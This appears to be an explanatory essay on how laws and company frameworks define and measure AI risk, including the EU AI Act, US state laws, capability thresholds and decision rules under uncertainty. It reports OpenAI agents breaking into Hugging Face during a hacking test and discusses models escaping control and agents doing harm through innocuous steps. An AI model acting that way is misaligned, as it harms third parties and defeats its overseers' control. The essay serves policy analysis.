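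Once the high-risk duties apply, a company will have to identify and estimate its system's risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". A company whose system is on the list of high-risk uses can avoid most of these duties by showing that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" in terms of severity, intensity, probability, duration and who would be affected, but the final list of definitions omits the term.

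### Three ways to combine probability and severity

Gasiola and colleagues describe three possible meanings of "combination". The simplest is expected harm. The second is a balancing exercise that weighs expected harm against the benefits of the system's purpose, and the effect of regulation against its cost. The third is "severity first", in which the regulator considers how bad a harm would be before considering how likely it is.

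The choice can change which systems count as high-risk. Here are three imaginary systems, with severity in made-up points:

| System and harm | Severity | Chance per year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking chatbot gives bad advice about fines | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Child-protection tool wrongly splits up a family | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Police tool reveals the names of protected witnesses | 100,000 | 0.005% | 5 |

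Suppose a regulator treats a system as high-risk if its expected harm is at least 10 points. The chatbot and the child-protection tool qualify, but the police tool doesn't, even though it could do by far the most damage. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot of expected harm.

A regulator that screens for severity first might drop every system below 100 points, then estimate probabilities for the rest. It would drop the chatbot and class the child-protection tool as high-risk. A regulator that screens for probability first might drop every system with less than a 50% chance of harm. It would keep only the chatbot, class it as high-risk, and never examine the child-protection tool.

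Both regulators end with the same test of expected harm, but the first step decides which systems reach it. The order wouldn't matter if they applied every test to every system. The police tool fails the final test either way, but a regulator that checks severity first has noticed it and could ban it however unlikely the harm is.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act mostly works this way. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, without requiring anyone to estimate how often this would do harm. Legislators also chose which uses to list as high-risk by how serious the consequences could be. Probability is considered later, for instance when a company argues that its system should come off the list.

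They combine this with the balancing reading because severity can't explain some of the exceptions. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is much the same in both cases, but the purpose differs. A strict probabilist would say that a good purpose makes a risk more acceptable without making it smaller. The Act considers size and acceptability together, since a system's purpose helps determine its risk class.

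This is a convincing account of the choices legislators have already made. It will be less useful to a company in 2028 that has reduced its system's risks and wants to know whether it must reduce them further, because none of the three readings defines how much risk is acceptable.

### How a company can report a risk of zero

Companies will do many of these assessments themselves, which gives them the opportunity for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues fear. A numerical example shows how much a company can gain by testing too little.

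Suppose a recruitment system unlawfully rejects one applicant in every 100. A company that tests it on 20 applicants has an 82% chance of seeing no unlawful rejections. If it sees none and treats probability as observed frequency, it can report a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any severity is zero. A more careful company that tests the same system on 1,000 applicants will probably find about ten unlawful rejections and report a probability of 1%, so the less careful company reports the lower risk.

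A Bayesian who began by treating every error rate as equally plausible would, after 20 clean tests, put the chance of an unlawful rejection at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. A cautious regulator could instead ask for an upper limit, the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of all the tests coming back clean. That limit is about 14% after 20 clean tests and 1% after 300.

Gasiola and colleagues mention upper limits as one option among many. An upper limit is especially useful because it reverses the incentive, since a company that wants a lower number has to test more. It is less useful for very rare harms, because a company would need about three million tests in which no harm occurred to bring the limit down to one in a million.

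### A ban that depends on foreseeability and consent

The newest part of the Act doesn't use probabilities. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who haven't consented. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

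To prove the second kind of violation, an authority has to show that users can get the system to produce such images repeatedly, without significant technical changes, and that the company's safeguards are inadequate. Investigators can test this by trying to produce the images themselves. They don't need to predict how many images people will make.

The law forbids a system from making an intimate picture of an adult unless that person has explicitly agreed to it. Contextualists would recognise this role for consent. But the drafters put consent in the ban and left it out of the definition of risk, so they could protect people who hadn't agreed without deciding whether consent is part of what risk means.

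### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk". Article 3 ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products that use the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, rights or society.

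This makes systemic risk relative to the leading models. Suppose a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and two years later the leading models are far more capable. Read literally, the definition no longer covers the older model, even though that model can still help a novice make the virus.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would cover about five to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Training compute is easy to measure, but it is a very poor indicator of how likely a model is to hurt anyone.

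Companies can show that they meet their duties by following a Code of Practice. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Code itself is voluntary, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The part on systemic risk, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks a company to do the following for each such risk:

- **Estimate the probability and severity of harm.** The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative.
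- **Set risk tiers.** The company must define these by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
- **Leave a safety margin.** It must allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, for later improvements to the model and for safeguards that people get around.
- **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** If it isn't, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

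The first item is probabilist, but it doesn't require a number. The Code's examples include a single word, such as "moderate", and an "unlikely" probability paired with a "high" impact. If one company uses "unlikely" for anything below 30% and another uses it only for anything below 1%, their reports can look identical even when their estimates are far apart. The Code's third example, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, would show the difference.

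A company must consider its estimate when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But the tiers must refer to capabilities and need not refer to probability, so the estimate may have little effect on the decision.

The safety margin is the Code's closest match to the knowledge-based conception, since weaker knowledge calls for a larger margin. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. But it doesn't specify how large a margin should be, and a company that knows little about its model may not realize how much it has missed.

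### California, New York and Illinois

American states have defined the harm more precisely than the EU has. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

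The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops that ban and uses California's definition instead.

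Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law can count a much smaller event as a catastrophe than the expert surveys do. The Delphi study's threshold was more than a million deaths. California's definition is closer to the smaller event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which the median expert thought 62% likely by the end of 2050. That estimate doesn't apply to California's definition, because the state's list of causes is narrower and its financial threshold is a hundred times lower. Still, a "catastrophic risk" under the law need not be remote.

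The money thresholds also imply different dollar values for human harm. If 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million in damage, compared with $100,000 per death in the Delphi study.

SB 53 doesn't set a limit on catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. It must follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about the risk. A company that honestly reported a 5% chance of catastrophe could still release its model if its own framework allowed it. Until someone sets a limit, auditors can check whether a company has kept its promises but not whether it has taken too much risk.

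### "Foreseeable" and "unreasonable"

Lawyers can use the words "foreseeable" and "unreasonable" to discuss risk without giving a number, but each requires different evidence. An event is foreseeable if a sensible person in the company's position could have anticipated that kind of event. Whether a risk is unreasonable also depends on what the company could have done about it.

American judges have sometimes answered the second question with arithmetic. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is at fault for leaving out a precaution if it would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Suppose an AI company could spend $5 million on a safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion accident. If the accident has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $10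 million, and leaving the safeguard out is unreasonable. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1 million, and leaving it out is reasonable, though the accident may be foreseeable in both cases.

California relied on foreseeability when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A court can consider that claim without assigning a probability to the break-in.

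Foreseeability is easier to use after an accident, when the event is known, although people then tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Before an accident, the concept rules out very little. Prominent researchers have warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, so in one sense extinction is foreseeable whether its probability is 10% or 0.01%.

### What the US Supreme Court demanded in 1980

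A court may require more than foreseeability when a government agency imposes costs on an industry. The best-known American example concerns benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. But OSHA had not shown how many workers, if any, were getting leukaemia at ten parts per million.

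The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit left workers facing a "significant risk". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

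Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between significant and insignificant risks. The agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that this requirement made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

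OSHA did the calculation and in 1987 set the limit at one part per million again. It estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about ten at the new limit.

The benzene decision interpreted one workplace law, and it doesn't stop a legislature from passing a stricter one. But if Congress told an agency to act against "significant" risks from AI, a court might require similar evidence, and the result could depend on what the judges took "risk" to mean.

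The expert in the earlier example saw a 90% chance that the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic was 0.2% and a 10% chance that it was 18.2%, for an average of 2%. An agency that considers any risk above 1% significant may act if risk is a degree of belief, because the risk is then 2%. But if risk is a fact about how hard it is to make a virus, there is a 90% chance that it is below 1%, so the agency hasn't shown that a significant risk is more likely than not.

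Hubinger's 10% estimate for extinction is 100 times Stevens's one in a thousand, but an agency that relied on it would still need reputable science to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor would testify that the estimate has no such support.

### Risk levels based on capability

AI companies' own frameworks mostly avoid such arguments by measuring what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels, "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

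OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results that it said supported the rating, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing.

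This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm. Success in every run doesn't mean a real attack would always succeed, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up had given the models extra access at the start.

Even a realistic test would show only how often an attempt succeeds. The other quantities in Murray and colleagues' estimates of cybercrime, such as the number of attackers, depend on conditions outside the laboratory. Suppose one company gives a model rated Critical to 100 users and another lets a million people download the same model. The rating is the same in both cases, but if one user in 10,000 attempts a serious attack each year, the first company can expect one attempt in a century and the second can expect 100 a year.

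A capability level is therefore a stand-in for risk. Laws often use stand-ins. For example, a driver over the blood alcohol limit breaks the law even if her own chance of crashing is tiny. The limit works because researchers have compared the blood of drivers who crashed with that of drivers who didn't, so legislators know roughly how much each drink adds to the danger. Nobody has comparable data on how much damage follows when a model moves from High to Critical.

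Capability levels still have a practical advantage, because a company can test a model before anyone has misused it. The company can then use the level to decide when to add safeguards or investigate further. But to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a regulator also needs to know who can use the model, how well the safeguards work and how well the likely victims can defend themselves.

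### Where AI practice departs from risk-management standards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds several mismatches between AI companies' practice and established risk management, including the use of capability levels. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power state acceptable risk as the probability of a given harm, whereas AI companies set capability thresholds. Some companies' policies bar the release of a model that reaches a threshold, while others require added safeguards. Companies also often omit the safety margin that the EU's Code calls for.

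Another mismatch is that safety engineers usually assess how much risk remains after all precautions, while many AI companies assess "marginal risk", meaning how much risk a model adds to some baseline, such as the risk from a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise gradually without anyone noticing. For example, if each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, every company can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

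Companies also tend to judge each risk separately. It isn't clear how they should combine the risk of cyberattacks with the risk of discrimination, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Capability tests are particularly unsuitable for assessing discrimination, which depends heavily on who uses a model and for what.

Telling companies to follow international standards wouldn't settle what risk means, because the standards differ too. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could list a delayed product launch among its main risks. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the AI Act's wording, defines risk in terms of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the guide because they put safety first.

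They identify problems and deliberately don't propose solutions. It is also hard to blame the companies for some of the mismatch, because a probability limit like those in aviation would require data that nobody has. The companies are easier to fault for leaving out safety margins and choosing different baselines, both of which they could change now.

### Can the legal definition cover extinction?

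Faroldi, a philosopher of law at the University of Pavia, doubts that better data would be enough. In his 2024 lecture he argued that the AI Act's risk management doesn't work for existential risk from general AI, by which he means highly autonomous systems that can learn as broad a range of tasks as people can. Under the Act, companies have to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them. He argued that nobody can identify the risks of general AI because nobody knows what it will be like. He also argued that the probability of an existential catastrophe is hard to estimate and that its severity can't be put on a familiar scale.

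The difficulty with severity is partly mathematical. Many people think extinction is worse than any number of smaller disasters. If an analyst gives extinction a finite severity, however large, enough smaller disasters will add up to more. If the analyst makes it infinite, any nonzero chance of extinction has infinite expected harm, so a 10% chance comes out no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance.

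The remaining step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, is harder than Faroldi thinks. He considers it easy because an existential risk should never be acceptable. But almost any advanced technology has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so a regulator who followed this rule strictly would have to ban far more than general AI. To exempt tiny chances, the regulator would have to say how small is small enough, which would require probabilities again. The Act's definition is also more flexible than Faroldi allows. It doesn't say that severity must be a number, so a severity-first regulator can put extinction at the top of the scale without calculating how many smaller disasters it equals.

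In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) makes a stronger argument, about AI agents that already exist. He says that the Act's approach to high-risk systems assumes that a system has an intended purpose, that people can foresee how others will misuse it, and that they can estimate the probability and severity of harm. All three assumptions hold for a coffee machine, but a general-purpose agent may have no purpose more specific than helping its user. It can combine actions in ways that no developer expected, and its own actions, such as sending an email or altering a file, can change the probability of harm.

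He thinks the rules on systemic risk have the same flaw, because they still ask companies to foresee harms before release. Many of the Code's suggested safeguards, such as filtering what a model produces, also check one output at a time, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent.

It can still make sense to assign probabilities to the harms an agent might cause even though, as Faroldi points out, nobody can list everything it might do. Human drivers are general agents too, and insurers estimate how often they crash without predicting what any one driver will do. Insurers can do this because they have records of millions of drivers, whose behaviour changes slowly. Companies replace their AI models every few months, so comparable data is lacking. That is a serious practical problem, but not a flaw in the idea of probability. Foreseeability doesn't require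 a complete list either. A company might foresee that an agent in a hacking test could attack a real website without foreseeing which website or how.

His proposals leave some room for probability. For agents with limited tasks in closed settings, he suggests estimating how often an agent will break stated rules, such as a ban on deceiving people. For general agents, he wants developers to build systems that treat the law as a reason for action, as people can, rather than simply weighing the penalty against the gain. But he says an observer can't reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a rule from one that merely complies with it. A regulator deciding whether to approve such an agent would therefore still need to test how often it breaks the rules and judge how far the results would hold after release.

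## How to choose a concept of risk for a regulatory decision

A regulator needs a concept of risk that lets companies work out what a rule allows, and a concept can describe a danger well without doing that. For example, an AI model may be risky when the people it endangers have no say over it, but a company can't tell from this whether it is allowed to release its model.

### Five tests for a legal criterion

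The five tests below are a proposal, not an established standard, but each responds to a problem that writers on risk regulation have described. A criterion of risk can carry a legal decision if it meets these conditions:

1. **The regulator can write it down in advance.** Many rules call for action against "catastrophic" or "irreversible" harm. A reviewer objected in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that such words are too vague to apply, and that it isn't clear how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.
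2. **Evidence can show whether someone has met it.** As Gasiola and colleagues note, nobody can measure the probability of an event that is extremely rare or has never happened, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon. Carpenter and colleagues think probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can even list the events it should cover.
3. **Different assessors reach similar answers.** The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers worked with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. A rule that allowed launches below 1 in 1,000 would have cleared or grounded the shuttle depending on whom NASA asked.
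4. **A court can review it.** Judges don't have to redo the assessment, but they must be able to see whether the regulator applied its own criterion and had evidence for its decision, as the US Supreme Court demanded in the benzene case.
5. **The regulated party can't choose the answer.** The EU's AI Act leaves many assessments to the companies themselves, which is why Gasiola and colleagues worry about risk hacking.

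A criterion can do well on these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Capability levels, for instance, are fairly easy to write down and test, but they are only a stand-in for risk.

### One release decision and three experts

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that speeds up medical research. Everyone agrees that the benefits are worth 500 lives a year, and that the worst danger is a catastrophe that would kill a million people. The regulator can allow the release, refuse it, or allow it with safeguards. The safeguards would make the catastrophe 20 times less likely, but would also slow down honest researchers, reducing the benefits by 100 lives a year.

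Expert A puts the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards at 1 in 10,000 a year. Expert B thinks the evidence doesn't support a single number and gives a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100. Expert C gives no probability, but objects that the public never consented to the danger and that the company did the assessment itself.

The first three rows of this table show the average number of lives saved each year, minus expected deaths and the cost of any safeguards:

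| | Plain release | Release with safeguards | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's estimate (1 in 10,000)** | 400 | 395 | 0 |
| **Bottom of B's range (1 in a million)** | 499 | 400 | 0 |
| **Top of B's range (1 in 100)** | −9,500 | −100 | 0 |
| **Largest regret on B's range** | 9,500 | 100 | 499 |

Three well-known rules lead to three different decisions:

- **Expected value** favours the option with the best average result. On A's estimate, plain release causes 100 expected deaths a year, which leaves 400 of the 500 lives. Safeguards reduce the expected deaths to five but cost 100 lives, which leaves 395. Plain release wins narrowly.
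- **Maximin** favours the option whose worst result is the least bad. On B's range, the worst results are −9,500 for plain release, −100 for release with safeguards and zero for refusal, so the regulator should refuse.
- **Minimax regret** favours the option that can never turn out to be a very bad mistake. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in the same circumstances. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, plain release is best and refusal falls short of it by 499. If the chance is 1 in 100, refusal is best and plain release falls short by 9,500. Safeguards never fall short by more than 100, so they win.

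In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski say a decision-maker should first discard any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. That eliminates none of the options here, because each is best for some probabilities: plain release below about 1 in 9,500, refusal above 1 in 125, and safeguards in between. Dominitz and Manski think there are reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining options, but no single best one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, finds that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

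Maximin and minimax regret both depend heavily on the top of B's range, which is probably the number with the least evidence behind it. If B lowered the top from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, safeguards would save 150 lives a year even in the worst case, and maximin would favour them. If B raised it to 1 in 50, the largest regret for safeguards would be 600 lives a year, and minimax regret would favour refusal.

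Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest a way to reduce this effect. It requires someone to choose a weight between zero and one for each possibility, instead of ruling it in or out. Suppose B includes 1 in 50 but gives it a weight of only a half. The regret for safeguards at that probability falls from 600 to 300, which is less than the 499 for refusal, so safeguards are again the better choice. Dominitz and Manski show that weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret always meet three simple standards of sensible choice, while weighted maximin often doesn't.

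Someone also has to decide what counts as a possibility. The table compares probabilities of catastrophe. If the regulator instead compared outcomes, including the catastrophe itself, both maximin and minimax regret would favour refusal, because a model with safeguards could still cause a million deaths. A law that only required a regulator to "minimise the maximum regret" would therefore fail the first test.

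### What Expert C's objection changes

C's objection concerns where the numbers came from, not the arithmetic. On A's estimate, plain release beats safeguards by only five lives. If an independent assessor put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 9,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, safeguards would win by 394 to 389. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within 11%, so a company that did its own assessment could get the answer it wanted without saying anything clearly false.

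Listening to more people can change what the regulator counts as harm. Suppose hospital staff say at a public hearing that, without the safeguards, the model will also cause small accidents that kill ten people a year. Plain release then falls to 390 on A's estimate, and release with safeguards becomes the better option. The company may have left the accidents out because it was asked only about catastrophes.

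Consent is harder to deal with. The regulator could require a vote in parliament before any release that might kill a million people. But refusing a release also affects people who haven't consented to the refusal, including the patients the model would have saved. C's objection is a good reason to change who makes the decision, but it doesn't show that the release should be refused.

### When to prepare for the worst case

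Some economists would tell B to give a single probability. Milton Friedman thought that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

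Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that regulators are more often in B's position, where they know only that the probability lies within certain limits. Sometimes the limits are enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. This kind of breakeven analysis doesn't settle the release decision, because the safeguards lead to 100 deaths a year and could prevent anywhere from about one to 9,500.

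Another shortcut is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and B's range shows why. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200. If every tenfold step is equally likely (from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and so on), the average is about 1 in 920. Both averages favour safeguards here, but in a closer case the decision could depend on which one the regulator used.

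Sunstein has become more sympathetic to maximin. In *Maximin* (2019), he called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. His later essay builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when we have no reliable probabilities, care little about what we could gain by taking the chance, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles. The first will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

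Critics usually object that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial, since everyone would prevent a catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. But real precautions are expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and many other hazards that are very bad and up to 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other hazards.

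Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by avoiding it. On B's range, adding safeguards improves the worst average result by 9,400 lives a year and loses at most 100, so the safeguards are well worth adding. Going from safeguards to refusal improves it by only another 100 and could lose 400. But if the worst case is the catastrophe itself, the answer to his first question strongly favours refusal. Sunstein admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. When a real catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

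His questions are good advice for a minister, but they would do badly on the third test, because two careful regulators could answer them differently.

### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties usually express this kind of caution through the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment, contains a weak one. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A meeting of environmentalists issued a stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration, in 1998. It covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

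In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version forbids every possible course of action, including doing nothing. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but deprive other patients of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. An expensive rule may also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. For example, a proposal to reduce arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. By the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, one person dies for every $7 million a regulation costs, so the arsenic rule could have killed nearly 30 people a year. He doesn't endorse that estimate, but a regulator applying the strong version couldn't ignore it.

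The release decision has the same problem. Releasing the model might kill a million people, and blocking the release would forgo benefits worth 500 lives a year. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both choices.

One reply from defenders of the precautionary principle is to ignore any danger that doesn't meet a minimum standard of evidence. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that this fails whenever the precaution's own side effects meet the same standard. Another reply is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. For example, a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, not to limit the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel thinks this is a bad reason to ignore resistance when setting a policy for all surgeons.

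He prefers to require that precautions be proportionate to the threat, and he divides this requirement into two conditions. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, cheaper ones are better. The rule must specify a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution.

Suppose the rule is "If there is a plausible way for an AI model to kill a million people, the government must restrict its release." Requiring safeguards is consistent with this rule, since the safeguards lead to 100 deaths a year and couldn't plausibly kill a million people. Refusing to allow the release is also consistent, but safeguards do less harm, so the rule favours them. If the rule said "forbid" instead of "restrict", only refusal would comply, because the model might kill a million people even with safeguards.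 And if the model might also prevent a natural pandemic that would kill a million people, a version of the rule that covered all decisions, not just those about AI models, would weigh against refusal too.

Steel's conditions therefore overcome the paralysis objection in many cases, but the result depends on how the rule is worded. That is acceptable if a legislature words the rule before it knows which models the rule will affect, but much less so if a regulator does it afterwards.

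Philosophers also dispute whether the precautionary principle is coherent. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no version of it can satisfy a few basic requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, rejected this argument, partly because it assumes that people can compare all the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* then extended Peterson's argument to cases where they can't. A legislature probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, since its more immediate problem is to define the harm and the evidence.

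*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law requires states to regulate AI, notes that Sunstein supports a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can work out its probability. His criticism therefore shouldn't be read as opposition to all precaution against AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests looking at how a harm would spread. The number of people infected with an engineered virus can double every few days, so a government that waits for proof may act too late, whereas bad tax advice from a chatbot doesn't spread from one victim to the next.

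### "Big Bang, Low Bar"

Price defends the simpler principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar". He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI was already doing harm. Price thought the editors should have been nearly certain that a warning from leading scientists was wrong before dismissing it, and that they weren't.

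He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. A criminal court instead lets some guilty people go so that it convicts fewer innocent ones. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse.

An obvious objection to multiplying probability by harm is "Pascal's mugging". A stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply even a tiny probability by enough deaths, it seems you have to hand it over. If regulators reasoned this way, anyone could stop any technology by describing a terrible enough disaster.

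Price calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This is a good reply to someone who compares Hubinger's 10% with a mugger's threat. But a mugger could also claim a probability of 10%, so the reply won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who object that nobody can justify the figure, not that it is small.

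The low bar also applies only to taking a danger seriously. An emergency room can tolerate false alarms because checking a healthy patient does little harm, but in the release decision, refusing the model because of a false alarm would lead to 500 more deaths a year. The principle therefore gives the regulator a strong reason to investigate the possible catastrophe, even at the bottom of B's range, but a much weaker reason to refuse the release.

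Price offers commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. He doesn't say what corresponds to a flight. If it is a year of operation, A's estimate is a thousand times the bound. If it is a conversation, the bound would allow a chatbot that has a billion conversations a year to cause a hundred catastrophes a year. His number would have to pass the first test before a regulator could use it.

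### Measures that need little agreement on probabilities

A regulator may be able to act without deciding whether A or B is right, for example by gathering information first. Suppose a year of research would show which end of B's range is correct. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million, the regulator can drop the safeguards and save another 99 lives a year. If it is 1 in 100, the regulator can withdraw the model and avoid an average loss of 100 lives a year. Either way, the research would save about 100 lives a year compared with keeping the safeguards forever.

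However, if the regulator refuses the model during the research and the model turns out to be safe, about 400 people die who could have lived, and it takes four years to make up for them. The regulator could instead allow the release with safeguards in the meantime, but only if it can withdraw the model later. That requires keeping the model on the company's own servers, where the company can switch it off, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

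More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Dominitz and Manski point out that a larger opinion poll reveals nothing new about the people who refuse to answer polls. Likewise, more laboratory tests may not show how a model behaves outside the laboratory. The regulator would need a different kind of evidence, such as a limited trial with real users.

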